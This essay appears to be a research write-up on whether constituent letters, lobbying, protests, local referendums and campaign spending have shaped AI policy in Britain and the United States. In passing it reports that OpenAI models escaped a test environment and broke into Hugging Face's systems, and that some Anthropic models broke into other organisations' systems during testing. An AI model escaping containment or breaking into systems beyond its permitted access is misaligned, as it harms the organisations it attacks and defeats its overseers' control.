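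In *Can Learning Constituency Opinion Affect How Legislators Vote?* (2011), Daniel Butler and David Nickerson tested the effect of informing legislators rather than pressuring them. They surveyed 10,690 people in New Mexico about spending proposals due before the state legislature in a special session, and sent a random half of the legislators the results for their own districts. Those legislators were much more likely than the others to vote as their constituents wanted, apparently because they had been willing to follow local opinion but hadn't known what it was.

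*The Limits of Lobbying*, by Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, reports four field experiments in two state legislatures, none of which detected an effect of lobbying on the legislators.

One likely reason for the difference is who was asking. A phone call from a voter puts slight electoral pressure on a legislator, and a survey of the district gives her new information. A lobbyist may do neither. The issues may also matter, because a legislator has little room to respond if she or her party has already decided, and few legislators have a fixed position on workplace smoking or a bullying bill.

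Chance could also explain some of it, because legislatures are small. Michigan's has 148 members. A simple comparison of two groups of 74, with votes evenly split, has a margin of error of about 16 percentage points, which is more than the 12-point effect that Bergan and Cole found. Researchers can narrow the margin by allowing for each member's party and past votes, but small experiments still tend to produce a statistically significant result only when they overestimate the effect. If journals prefer to publish such results, the true effect of a call is probably below 12 points. Null results from small samples are also weak evidence, since a small experiment can easily miss an effect of five points.

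None of the positive results comes from Congress. A member of the New Hampshire House represents about 3,300 people, so a few emails come from a noticeable share of the district, whereas a member of the US House represents about 760,000. The legislators in these experiments also didn't face anything like the AI industry's lobbying or the argument that China would pull ahead. The experiments make it reasonable to believe that constituents can sometimes change a vote, but the measured effects can't be applied to a federal AI bill.

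### What lawmakers think the public wants

Letters could matter most where politicians are badly informed about their voters, as they often are. In *Constituency Influence in Congress* (1963), Warren Miller and Donald Stokes compared what members of the US House thought their districts wanted with what voters there said. The correlation (1 is a perfect match, 0 is no relationship) was 0.63 for civil rights, which dominated politics at the time, but only 0.19 for foreign affairs and 0.17 for social welfare.

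Congressional staff are no better at judging what constituents think. Alexander Hertel-Fernandez, Matto Mildenberger and Leah Stokes surveyed about a hundred senior aides for *Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress* (2019). The aides consistently misjudged constituents' opinions on policies such as background checks for gun buyers and limits on carbon dioxide. Those who relied more on business and conservative groups for information had more distorted views. Aides also tended to assume that constituents agreed with them.

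Letters can mislead lawmakers about public opinion. David Broockman and Christopher Skovron (2018), in *Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion among Political Elites*, surveyed 3,765 state-level politicians and found that those in both parties greatly overestimated support for conservative policies. One possible reason was that Republican voters had been contacting legislators more than Democrats had. If so, contact does influence politicians, because they judge public opinion partly by who contacts them. But a small group that writes often can then convince a legislator that it speaks for the whole district.

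Correcting these mistakes is harder than the New Mexico experiment suggests. Joshua Kalla and Ethan Porter offered 2,346 American legislators an online summary of opinion in their districts. Only 11 per cent opened it, and those who did were no better at judging what their constituents wanted. It is probably much better to give legislators figures when they are about to make a decision on the issue, as the New Mexico experiment did.

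Surveys of staff give a more favourable picture of constituents' influence. In one survey, about 70 per cent of congressional offices said that fewer than 50 personal messages would be enough for an undecided member to consider doing what the writers asked. This is weaker evidence than an experiment, because a member may consider a request without granting it, and an aide can't observe how the member would have voted without the letters. Aides also have a reason to say that their office listens to voters. Their preference for personal messages over templates is more believable, because a message that takes effort shows that the writer cares and might remember the issue on election day.

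Meetings may be more persuasive than letters, but they are harder to get. In *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (2016), Kalla and Broockman worked with a political group that asked 191 congressional offices to meet with local supporters, all of whom had donated to campaigns. The group told only some of the offices, chosen at random, that the supporters were donors. In those offices, senior officials such as members of Congress and their chiefs of staff were three to four times as likely to make themselves available. Ordinary citizens can get a meeting, but it is more likely to be with a junior aide.

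### Does policy follow average citizens at all?

A letter might persuade a representative without changing the law, if other people decide what passes. *Testing Theories of American Politics* (Gilens and Page, 2014) examined 1,779 proposed changes to American national policy between 1981 and 2002. It compared whether the government adopted each change with the views of middle-income people, people at the 90th income percentile and organised interest groups. The views of middle-income people had almost no effect once theedges of the other two groups were taken into account. Changes favoured by 80 per cent of the public were adopted only 43 per cent of the time.

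Critics reply that the rich and the middle class usually want the same things. Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien reanalysed the data in *When Do the Rich Win?* (2017) and found that majorities of the two groups disagreed on only 185 of the 1,779 proposals. The rich got their way on 53 per cent of those and the middle class on 47 per cent, a small advantage for the rich. Such frequent agreement also makes it hard to tell statistically whose views had the effect. Peter Enns argued in *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation* (2015) that average citizens mostly get what they would get if politicians listened to them, though possibly only because richer people want it too.

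This doesn't fully answer Gilens and Page, since people who get their way only when the rich agree have no influence of their own. But their "near-zero" finding is weaker evidence about letters than it seems, because it concerns opinions that people gave to pollsters, and most of those people probably never contacted anyone. Paul Burstein's 2003 review, *The Impact of Public Opinion on Public Policy*, found that opinion had a significant effect in about three-quarters of the estimates he examined, and a larger effect on high-salience issues. A letter-writing campaign tries to raise an issue's salience as well as report an opinion.

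The 43 per cent figure is more troubling for people who want AI restrained. A bill can die at many points in American government, so those who want a new law start at a disadvantage even with a large majority behind them. Blocking a change is easier, and this helped opponents of federal limits on state AI laws in 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 in their favour.

### ControlAI in the British Parliament

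The best-documented attempt to lobby legislators about catastrophic AI risk is ControlAI's campaign in Britain. ControlAI is a non-profit that wants governments to prohibit superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental tasks. It began approaching British politicians in late 2024 with no contacts in Parliament. By 5 May 2026, after more than 160 meetings, 125 politicians had signed its statement. These figures come from an Effective Altruism Forum post by lgonza and a co-author. Both belong to Torchbearer Community, which some ControlAI staff helped found, and they invited ControlAI to comment on their draft. They disclosed all this, but their data came largely from ControlAI.

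About three staff members did most of the work. Nearly half of the politicians who had not already backed the campaign signed after a briefing, not counting those who signed by email or before the meeting began. There was no control group, and politicians who agree to a meeting about AI are presumably more open to the argument than those who decline. Still, probably few of them would have signed a statement about human extinction unprompted. García Martínez writes in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that parliamentary staff and MPs had warned the campaigners that nobody would sign a statement containing the word "extinction".

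Constituents' emails seem to have added much less than meetings. ControlAI's British subscribers sent more than 10,000, and lgonza and the co-author credit them with directly producing about five to ten of the 125 supporters, or one signature for every 1,000 to 2,000 emails. The gap is smaller when measured in time. If an email takes five minutes, each of those signatures took citizens a combined 10 to 21 working days. Each of the remaining signatures took about nine working days of staff time, based on three staff working for 16 months. However, the staff needed salaries, while each citizen gave up only five minutes.

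The estimate of five to ten could be too high or too low. Some of those politicians might have signed later after a briefing, in which case the emails only made them sign sooner. But García Martínez, who delivered the briefings, thinks emails also made MPs more aware of the problem, which would have helped the briefings succeed. She says the first ten supporters were the hardest to win, and that after 40 or 50, supporters began to introduce colleagues. Most of the emails came in the second half of 2025, too late to explain the campaign's early growth.

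The campaign probably added fewer supporters each month between January and early May 2026 than in its first year, although she describes support as spreading faster and faster. It had more than 110 supporters according to a report on ControlAI's results to January, which Andrea (2026) posted online, and 125 in early May. Its supporters were becoming more active, however, with two debates in the House of Lords and questions to ministers.

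### What a signature commits a politician to

The statement cites calls by eminent scientists and company leaders to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority. Its signatories agree that superintelligent systems would compromise national and global security, and that Britain should keep its promise to introduce binding regulation of the most powerful AI. Signing is a public act that a politician might later have to defend, but it doesn't oblige anyone to vote for a particular bill. The statement doesn't call for a ban, although ControlAI wants one.

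Supporters can therefore want quite different things. Luciana Berger, who leads the campaign in the House of Lords, told Ahmed (2026), in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*, that success for her would include both guardrails on superintelligence and serious investment in Britain's own AI. Someone who thinks more AI developers mean more danger might welcome the guardrails but worry about the investment.

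The total of 125 also overstates the campaign's voting strength. It includes 32 members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. The other 93 are split almost evenly between the two Houses at Westminster, so about 46 are MPs, or 7 per cent of the House of Commons. Elections can also reduce such support. The Conservative Environment Network, one of eight campaigns that lgonza and the co-author used for comparison, fell from more than 130 MPs to 49 after the 2024 election.

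Another of the eight campaigns, Friends of the Earth's Big Ask, shows that mass letter-writing can contribute to a law. After it began in 2005, some 200,000 people wrote to their MPs asking for binding cuts in greenhouse gases, 412 MPs signed a motion of support, and the Climate Change Act passed in 2008. But Friends of the Earth had more than a hundred staff and a hundred allied groups, and most politicians already accepted that climate change was a problem. The comparison also can't show how often such efforts fail, because its authors chose well-known, relatively successful campaigns.

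### What became of the amendment

On 18 March 2026 Alex Sobel, a Labour MP who supports ControlAI's campaign, tabled an amendment, drafted with ControlAI's help, to a government bill on cyber security. The amendment, new clause 12, would have allowed regulations giving a minister the power to shut down data centres or AI systems in an emergency that threatened large-scale harm. The full text, in Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), also required a report every six months on possible causes of such emergencies, including superintelligent AI. Eleven MPs backed it, including a former Conservative science minister, according to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*.

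The Commons debated the bill on 16 June. Melanie Ward, another Labour MP, argued that Britain must be able to switch off dangerous systems and currently could not. According to Hansard (2026), the official record of Parliament, the minister replied that the bill already let the government give orders to regulated organisations when a compromised network threatened national security, such as an order to stop using an AI model and isolate it. Sobel wanted a broader power that would also have made data centres install shutdown equipment and practise using it. MPs rejected the three other amendments they voted on that day, according to Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*. They never voted on new clause 12, and the bill went to the House of Lords without it.

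Lord Clement-Jones, who also supports the campaign, proposed a similar power there. The government rejected it, arguing that Britain couldn't simply turn AI off and that blocking models at home would not stop people building or misusing them elsewhere (TechRadar, *Why kill switches won't contain AI incidents*). This objection is about risk, so its strength doesn't depend on how many voters write in favour of the amendment. It is only partly convincing, since a shutdown could still contain an emergency that began in a British data centre.

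Sobel tried again on 8 September with a bill to prohibit superintelligence altogether. ControlAI drafted this one too, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026). Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, signed a letter asking the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support it. The government said the bill was not the right approach (Stan, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, 2026). Parliament scheduled the next debate for 13 November, but bills from individual MPs rarely become law without the government's help. The letter is still better evidence of commitment than the original statement, because its signatories asked for a specific law that the government opposed.

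Government policy then changed on 19 October, when ministers proposed their own amendment to the cyber security bill to help them learn how AI security incidents happen and prevent more of them. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) describes a new government clause that would give ministers broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. If Parliament passes the clause and ministers use it, it could matter more than a switch in a British data centre.

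ControlAI's supporters had spent months telling ministers that the bill was too weak on AI, so they may deserve some credit. But security breaches by AI models are a strong rival explanation, since any government might have sought new powers after them. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then found that some of its own models had broken into three organisations' systems during testing. The campaign's main effect may have been that some legislators already had a proposal ready when the breaches came, much as the campaign against fallout had brought a test ban under discussion before the Cuban missile crisis.

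Backbench support also has less influence in Britain than the number of signatures suggests, because ministers control most legislation. In official disclosures for the five quarters to the end of 2025, lgonza and a co-author counted at least 530 ministerial meetings about AI with the industry and its supporters, and about one with ControlAI. Ministers were hearing far more from companies than from people who wanted those companies restrained, though meetings don't prove influence.

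### Messages to Congress

The American campaign has generated many more messages but has produced fewer results so far. ControlAI says it has helped citizens send over 195,000 messages asking elected officials to prohibit superintelligence, and has briefed more than 100 members of Congress and staff since mid-2025. Most of the briefings were for staff. By May 2026 the campaign had met 18 members of Congress in person, about 3 per cent of the total, with little more than one full-time employee working on it.

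There are far fewer writers than messages. By January 2026, according to Andrea, about 30,000 people in Britain and the United States had sent 160,000 messages, or roughly five each. An American who writes to her representative and both senators sends three messages at once. If the same ratio holds for the 195,000 messages, they came from about 37,000 people, or one American adult in 7,000.

Spread evenly, 195,000 messages would be about 360 for each of the 535 members of Congress. If 50 messages were enough to win over an undecided member, many members should already support a ban. The messages may have been too similar to one another, or have gone to members who had already made up their minds. They may also have changed some minds without anyone measuring it. The messages are evidence that people made an effort, but not that they had influence, because ControlAI has published no American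 equivalent of the estimate of five to ten British supporters.

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Sanders said would keep AI from escaping human control, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders introduces bill to ban artificial superintelligence*. The bill would outlaw superintelligence and pause the development of advanced AI more generally until the United States had safety rules. The 195,000 messages had asked for a ban, but they may not have prompted this bill. ControlAI had been offering its own, narrower draft to offices in both parties. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, ControlAI's founder, Miotti, mentions the Sanders and Casar bill separately and attributes lawmakers' new alarm to a warning from Jacob Coxon, an engineer who had just resigned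 from Anthropic.

Events also seem to have prompted an earlier proposal. In July, days after OpenAI's disclosure, Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, announced a bill to let the government order AI companies to slow or shut down dangerous models (Politico, *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms*, 2026). Lieu needed little persuading because he had already signed a statement on the risk of extinction from AI before ControlAI began its campaign.

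The Sanders and Casar bill had not become law by early December. Unpassed bills lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so supporters will have to reintroduce it. In November, Reason magazine reported that Casar's priority for the next Congress was a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI. A letter supporting that ban would be more useful in 2027, if the vote is close enough for a few undecided members to decide it.

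## Have elections, ballot measures and protests changed AI policy?

Letters and meetings can influence politicians who already hold office. Voters can replace those politicians, and the fear of losing votes can lead them to change their positions before an election. Marches may also change their positions, but as with the nuclear protests, it is hard to tell whether politicians are responding to the marchers or to the events that alarmed both groups.

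### Rallies and rain

In *Do Political Protests Matter?*, Madestam, Shoag and colleagues (2013) used the weather to get round this problem. On 15 April 2009, the deadline for filing American tax returns, the Tea Party, a new conservative movement, held more than 500 rallies, which drew between 440,000 and 810,000 people. Rain keeps people at home, and once researchers allow for how often it rains in a place in April, whether it rained there that day is a matter of luck. Comparing dry places with wet ones is therefore close to an experiment that randomly chooses which towns get a big rally.

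The dry places moved further to the right. For each extra 0.1 per cent of the population that protested, the Republican share of the vote in the 2010 midterm elections rose by 1.9 percentage points. In a hypothetical but realistic district of 700,000 people where 250,000 vote, 700 more protesters would mean about 4,750 more Republican votes, or nearly seven per protester. Members of Congress also voted more conservatively after large rallies in their districts. This effect did not fade as politicians learned more about local opinion in other ways, so Madestam and colleagues doubt that the rallies worked mainly by informing politicians. They think that people met at the rallies, formed local groups and then persuaded their neighbours.

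The method assumes that rain affected politics only by changing attendance. A single weather system can also cover many rallies, so 500 rallies provide far fewer than 500 independent observations. As a check, the researchers repeated the analysis with rainfall on other dates from 1980 to 2008, and none produced a cumulative effect as large. It is harder to know how far the result applies to other movements. Unlike the Tea Party, people who march about AI have no major party ready to run their candidates.

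In *Agenda Seeding*, Wasow (2020) studied black-led protests in the United States between 1960 and 1972. In counties near nonviolent protests, the Democratic share of the presidential vote rose by 1.6 to 2.5 per cent. Violent protests had the opposite effect. Using rainfall again, he estimated that in 1968 they shifted 1.5 to 7.9 per cent of white voters towards the Republicans, probably enough to decide the election. He attributes these effects to news coverage. Civil rights organisers often marched in the morning so that film could reach New York in time for the evening news, and peaceful marchers won the most sympathy when police or vigilantes attacked them. The share of Americans who called civil rights the country's most important problem rose from about 5 per cent in December 1962 to 48 per cent in mid-1963, then fell almost as quickly.

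In an interview with Stanford Social Innovation Review, the political scientist Ryan Enos urged caution in drawing lessons from Wasow's work, because racial politics has changed and the riots of the 1960s were far more destructive than recent ones. AI protests also give television crews less to film, since nobody has attacked the protesters as police attacked marchers in Alabama.

Activists often cite a figure from the political scientist Erica Chenoweth, who found that hardly any government had survived once 3.5 per cent of its population joined a campaign against it. In the United States that would be about 12 million people. But the figure comes from twentieth-century and early twenty-first-century campaigns to bring down a government or end an occupation, and passing a law on AI requires neither. Chenoweth has since identified exceptions, including Bahrain in 2011, and describes the figure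 as a pattern in past cases rather than a target. Many campaigns succeeded with far fewer people. A movement that can bring 3.5 per cent of a country onto the streets probably already has wide support, which may explain its success more than the size of the protests does.

### The vote of 99 to 1

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most of their own AI laws for ten years. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove that clause. The vote was probably the AI industry's worst defeat in Congress up to then.

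Much of the visible pressure came from people in office. Forty state attorneys general from both parties, 17 Republican governors and more than 260 state legislators wrote to Congress against the moratorium, defending their own powers as well as their constituents. Child-safety groups also campaigned against it, and musicians wanted to protect a Tennessee law against AI imitations of their voices. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, agreed with the moratorium's main sponsor, Ted Cruz, to shorten it to five years. She then abandoned the deal and joined Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, in proposing to remove the clause.

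The margin overstates senators' opposition to the moratorium. Once it was clearly going to lose, its supporters had little reason to go on record for it, and Cruz himself voted to remove it. Citizens played some part in the defeat, because the parents' groups spoke for many of them and polls favored their position, but nobody has measured how much that influenced Blackburn or anyone else. The victory was also incomplete, because in December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order aimed at blocking state regulation of AI (Computer Weekly). An executive order can't repeal a state law, but this one directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

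### Marches about AI

The best-known AI protest group is PauseAI, which began in the Netherlands in 2023 and wants a worldwide pause on developing more powerful models. By early 2025, its British branch had never drawn 50 people to a protest. In February 2026, the branch helped to organise a march of about 300 people past the offices of OpenAI and other companies in London. The organisers called it the largest protest yet to focus solely on the risks of AI. About half of the marchers came with Pull the Plug, a group concerned mainly with the harm that AI already does.

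PauseAI's British organisers estimate that attendance at their protests doubles about every seven months. Going from 300 marchers to a million takes about 12 doublings, so at that rate a London march would reach a million people around the end of 2032. Growth from 50 people to 300 is a weak basis for this forecast, and the organisers expect that a serious accident would speed up growth.

A small group can still get results by other means. In August 2025 more than 60 British politicians signed a PauseAI letter complaining that Google DeepMind had not let the government's AI Security Institute test its Gemini 2.5 Pro model before release. A couple of months later the company gave the institute early access to the next model, Gemini 3 Pro. The letter may have helped, but so may press coverage of the same complaint, and the company might have given access anyway. In September 2025 protesters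 went on hunger strike outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco and Google DeepMind's in London, but neither company agreed to stop developing AI.

### Company leaders ask for a slowdown

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI development to slow down. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed him. All four run companies that protesters had been asking to slow down, which raises the question of whether public pressure influenced them.

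Most American voters already wanted slower AI development in August 2023, but AI companies sped up for the next three years. Public opinion stayed much the same throughout, so it can't explain why the companies' leaders spoke up in September 2026.

Events that summer explain the timing better. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped. On 28 July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the American government to support an international effort to control the pace of automated AI development. Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, warning about human extinction, and the Center for AI Safety's newsletter described a surge in public attention. That surge and the executives' calls came within weeks of each other, so each may have encouraged the other. Executives had also been alarming the public for some time. Nathaniel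 Persily, a Stanford law professor, said at a Newsweek event that their warnings about job losses and other dangers had reinforced people's anxieties (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*).

Calling for a slowdown in AI development doesn't by itself slow it. In a November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei proposed laws that would let the government block risky training and require both outside testing and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model is used to help build its successor. He opposes a general pause. Congress would have to pass these laws, and David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, dismissed the plan as "regulatory capture", meaning rules shaped by an industry for its own benefit.

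### Data centres on the ballot

Americans have had far more direct influence over the data centres that run AI. In April 2026 Port Washington, a small city in Wisconsin, voted by about two to one to restrict future data centres. *Wisconsin city passes nation’s first anti-data-center referendum* (Katzenberger, 2026) described the vote as the first of its kind. By 13 November voters had decided 47 measures on data centres, and in 46 of them they chose the side that wanted limits (McCauley, 2026, *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026*).

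Most of these votes took place on 3 November, the day of the midterm elections. NDTV Profit reported that 43 cities had voted to restrict data centres, though other trackers' totals differed slightly. *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026) covered 41 local measures. Voters approved 27 that limited or opposed data centres and rejected 13 that would have helped or endorsed them. The only exception was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a new review requirement. Ohio accounted for 21 of the 40 defeats for data centres, with voters passing 15 restrictions and rejecting six proposals favourable to developers.

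Only five of the measures in the 40-to-1 result banned data centres completely. Twelve were partial bans, often applying only to large sites, and three were six-month moratoriums in Maine. Nine of the 40 were advisory votes. The towns were also not a random sample. Of the 38 measures scheduled by September, 31 had reached the ballot through citizens' petitions, according to *Ohio leads states in number of local ballot measures on data centers* (Byrne, 2026), and opponents are more likely to collect signatures where they expect to win.

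Those petitions show how much influence a few people can have in a small town. In Clarksville, Arkansas, 425 signatures were enough to force a referendum on an ordinance authorising up to $50 billion in bonds for a data centre's equipment. A resident who collected 50 signatures would have supplied more than a tenth of that total. WOWO's *Ohio voters reject data center projects in all 18 communities* reports that voters in Piqua, Ohio, banned data centres and removed three city commissioners, including the mayor, who had approved a project for Meta a year earlier. The removals may also influence commissioners in nearby towns who are about to vote on data centres.

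Public opposition can change plans for data centres before anybody votes. The developer of a proposed data centre in Monterey Park, California, withdrew in March 2026, Governing reported. Residents voted for a ban in June, and no organised campaign opposed it. In Texas, the Republican governor, Greg Abbott, had said his state would be the "epicenter of AI development". As the election approached, he announced that Texas would stop issuing new permits for data centres, according to Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers*. An automatic system still issued some permits until an advocacy group noticed and officials shut it down. Abbott lost anyway, to a Democrat who promised a full moratorium. His reversal is among the clearest signs that voters changed a policy on AI infrastructure in 2026, because he had wanted the opposite and had an obvious reason to fear losing the election.

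### What the voters were thinking about

In NBC's exit poll, 23 per cent of voters called data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33 per cent called them a "major" factor. But in an October poll by the New York Times and Siena, fewer than 1 per cent named AI and data centres as the most important issue in that vote, and in a Gallup poll they ranked 10th out of 11, according to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. Brent Buchanan, a Republican pollster, found that AI came last among the factors driving people's votes, at 1 per cent.

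Both sets of results can be true, because a voter can call several issues major factors but name only one as the most important. As with the nuclear freeze, many people held the popular opinion but voted on other grounds. Most Republicans told CBS News that they opposed a new data centre in their area, but they still mostly voted for Republican candidates, many of whom had supported the industry (*Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections*).

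The Democrats won both houses of Congress, and some opponents of AI took credit. An August survey of 1,000 adults gives their claim some support. *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms*, the researchers' article in Talking Points Memo, reports that people who opposed data centres were more likely to plan to vote Democratic, even after controlling for party loyalty and ideology. But a single survey can't show whether the opposition or the voting preference came first, and some people may have turned against data centres because Trump was promoting them.

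There was also a large national swing that had other causes. In a poll of about 80,000 voters, reported in Boston 25 News' *How key demographic groups voted in the 2026 midterms*, most named the economy or the state of democracy as the top issue facing the country, and about four in ten said they had voted to express opposition to Trump. A Democrat who campaigned against data centres that year might also have won by campaigning on another issue, such as petrol prices. Sherrod Brown won a Senate seat in Ohio by about five points after calling his opponent "the face of data centers", but nobody knows how much the slogan contributed to his margin.

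The local measures are better evidence of what people think about data centres, because voters were deciding on nothing else. Persily saw little difference between how Democratic and Republican areas voted on them, which a swing towards one party can't easily explain.

### Seventeen candidates and forty-eight

Two rival political networks, both with money from people who profit from AI, spent heavily on the midterms. Public First, backed by Anthropic, wants stricter regulation and says it spent more than $63 million. Ten of its 17 congressional candidates won. Leading the Future wants light national rules that would override state laws, and it spent at least $54 million. Its donors include the investor Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. NDTV Profit reported that 41 of the network's 48 candidates had won, with two races undecided.

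On these figures, Leading the Future's candidates won 85 per cent of the time and Public First's 59 per cent. This does not mean that Leading the Future spent its money better, or that voters preferred its views. It gave much of its support to candidates in safe seats, many of whom had little record on AI. An invented example shows how much difference that makes. Suppose that 40 of its 48 candidates had a 98 per cent chance of winning and the other eight had an even chance, and that its money changed nothing at all:

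*expected winners = 40 × 0.98 + 8 × 0.5 = 43.2*

The network would then win about 43 seats without influencing any of them. By the same reasoning, a group that backed 17 candidates in even contests would expect 8.5 winners, so ten would be slightly better than luck. Measuring the money's effect would require knowing how the same candidates would have done without it. Spending on close races gives a rough idea, and there the national swing seems to have outweighed any effect of the money. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that most of the Republicans whom either network supported in the closest contests lost. The title refers to Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate whose Democratic opponent called her "Data Center Darline". She lost despite $4.8 million in support from Leading the Future's affiliates.

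The results are also weak evidence of what voters think about AI policy, because many voters never heard about it from either network. *Three questions that will define AI's political power* (Curi, 2026) reported on the eve of the election that both networks' advertisements largely avoided the subject. Presumably the networks had found that other issues won more votes.

Leading the Future's most prominent success was the defeat of Alex Bores, a New York legislator who co-wrote his state's AI safety law. The group spent more than $8 million against him in a Democratic primary for Congress in June. Public First spent about $15 million supporting him, so his side was not outspent. The winner, Micah Lasher, also campaigned on AI safety and favours regulation, so the result doesn't show that voters rejected it. Legislators elsewhere could still easily conclude that writing an AI safety law invites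 an expensive attack.

Bores lost, but two other state legislators won seats in the House with Public First's help: Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 53, and Manny Rutinel, who sponsored Colorado's AI law. Bores's defeat may have hurt the donors who funded the campaign against him. It spurred supporters of AI safety to organise, and Brockman dropped a planned second donation of $25 million after OpenAI's staff objected. In October Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

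Campaign spending doesn't guarantee a politician's support either. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect, who then endorsed state AI regulations that its donors oppose. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, expects members of Congress to fear voters on this issue more than they fear the industry's spending. That is plausible when voters and the industry conflict in public, as they did over data centres. It is less plausible for the details of a bill about testing AI models, which few voters will follow as closely as lobbyists do.

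### What the new Congress can do

By early December the midterms had changed who would make federal AI policy but not the policy itself. The new Congress first meets in January 2027. Most bills need 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster, so Democrats can't pass an AI law without some Republicans. Trump can veto whatever passes, and overriding him takes two-thirds of both houses. Leading the Future's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, pointed to the 60-vote requirement after the election, and his side has the easier task because it only needs to block bills.

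The same obstacles protect some of the gains that opponents of the industry have already made. A new attempt to stop states from regulating AI would also need 60 votes in the Senate as an ordinary bill. New rules are therefore most likely to come from the states. Democrats will control most state legislative chambers for the first time since before the 2010 elections, and states introduced more than 1,000 AI bills over their last two sessions. One large state's rule can affect the whole country if companies find it simplest to follow that rule everywhere.

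A few winning candidates campaigned on catastrophic risk itself. Abdul El-Sayed, the senator-elect from Michigan, wants to ban superintelligence and create a cabinet-level agency for AI. Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia, who was re-elected, used his victory speech to attack technology billionaires who build bunkers while warning that their products could cause human extinction. Two senators can draft bills, delay others and question witnesses, but most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster in the Senate.

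### Does stopping a data centre make anyone safer?

Very few of the people who voted against data centres seem to have been trying to prevent a catastrophe. In the August survey, 65 per cent of Americans opposed data centres in their communities. When asked for reasons, 28 per cent of respondents mentioned the environment, 15 per cent their quality of life and 10 per cent their utility bills. Only 13 per cent expressed distrust of AI or the industry, and that includes people whose worries had nothing to do with extinction. But a power shortage would slow down an AI company whatever the voters' motives.

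The effect of blocking a data centre depends on whether the company can build somewhere else. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that developers plan 1,000 sites, voters block 100 and developers find replacements for 90. The country ends up with 1 per cent less computing capacity than it would have had, and another 9 per cent arrives late because finding replacements takes time. In practice, more than 145 data-centre projects had been delayed or cancelled by early August 2026, according to S&P Global figures cited in HeadTopics' *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*. But delaying one building by a year may not delay a new model at all if the company has enough capacity elsewhere.

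Much of the construction will go ahead regardless. Ohio has more than 200 data centres planned or under construction, and those with permits will largely proceed, according to WVXU's *Here's how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026). State laws often protect approved projects. National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot*, written by lawyers who advise developers, says that demand for computing remains strong and that sites with approval and power are becoming more valuable because they will face less new competition. The biggest AI companies already have many such sites, so local limits might hold back their smaller rivals more than the companies closest to superintelligence.

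Some data centre construction may leave the United States. The Cato Institute links the backlash to Google's announcement of a $15 billion expansion in Malaysia, although Google may have had other reasons. Trump has threatened to penalise American companies that build abroad. Moving a data centre to another country could slightly increase the risk if it prevents American inspectors from examining powerful models.

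Local votes would matter more for catastrophic risk if they spread until companies had no convenient place to build. Many of the measures apply above 25 megawatts, which exempts ordinary data centres but covers the very large ones that train the most capable models. A group called Conserve Ohio is collecting signatures for a 2027 vote on adding a similar limit to the state's constitution, and Texas will have a governor who has promised a moratorium. If several large states acted together, they might slow the leading companies noticeably. Whether the extra time made anyone safer would depend on how people used it, for example whether they improved methods of controlling AI or just waited for the power supply to catch up.

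The industry could also resolve the public's complaints without reducing catastrophic risk, much as the nuclear test ban ended most of the fallout but not the arms race. After the vote, one trade group announced a voluntary pledge to avoid straining local power and water supplies.

### The case against public pressure

Some people think the public will pressure governments into adopting rules that do more harm than good. The Cato Institute argues that pressure to "do something" about chatbots and children could produce laws that threaten free speech and privacy, and that one state's law can end up governing developers everywhere. It accepts that towns should decide for themselves whether to allow data centres, but objects to Senator Bernie Sanders using their votes to argue for a national ban. Andrew Mamo, who advises Democratic candidates, also opposes a national ban on building them, because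 some parts of the country want the investment.

Some measures already show signs of poor design. Critics say the 25-megawatt limits rest on outdated figures and are difficult to measure. One Kansas measure that opponents of data centres count as a victory banned a type of battery storage, which poses no danger of the kind that worries El-Sayed. Nuclear power shows that the public can win restrictions that lead to deaths, so the worry about poor design is reasonable. But voters in November could only answer the questions on their ballots, and most of those were about land. There are better questions to ask. Persily, for instance, suggested testing models before release and reporting incidents, and said that existing liability law could not deal with an existential risk.

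The other objection is that American restraint would help China. Leading the Future's allies frame this as a matter of preserving American competitiveness. It is an argument about catastrophic risk only if the restraint would let Chinese developers catch up and they would be less careful than American ones. In that case, a successful campaign could raise the risk. If American companies have a comfortable lead, they can give up part of it to work on safety, and none would fall behind the others if a rule required all of them to do so.

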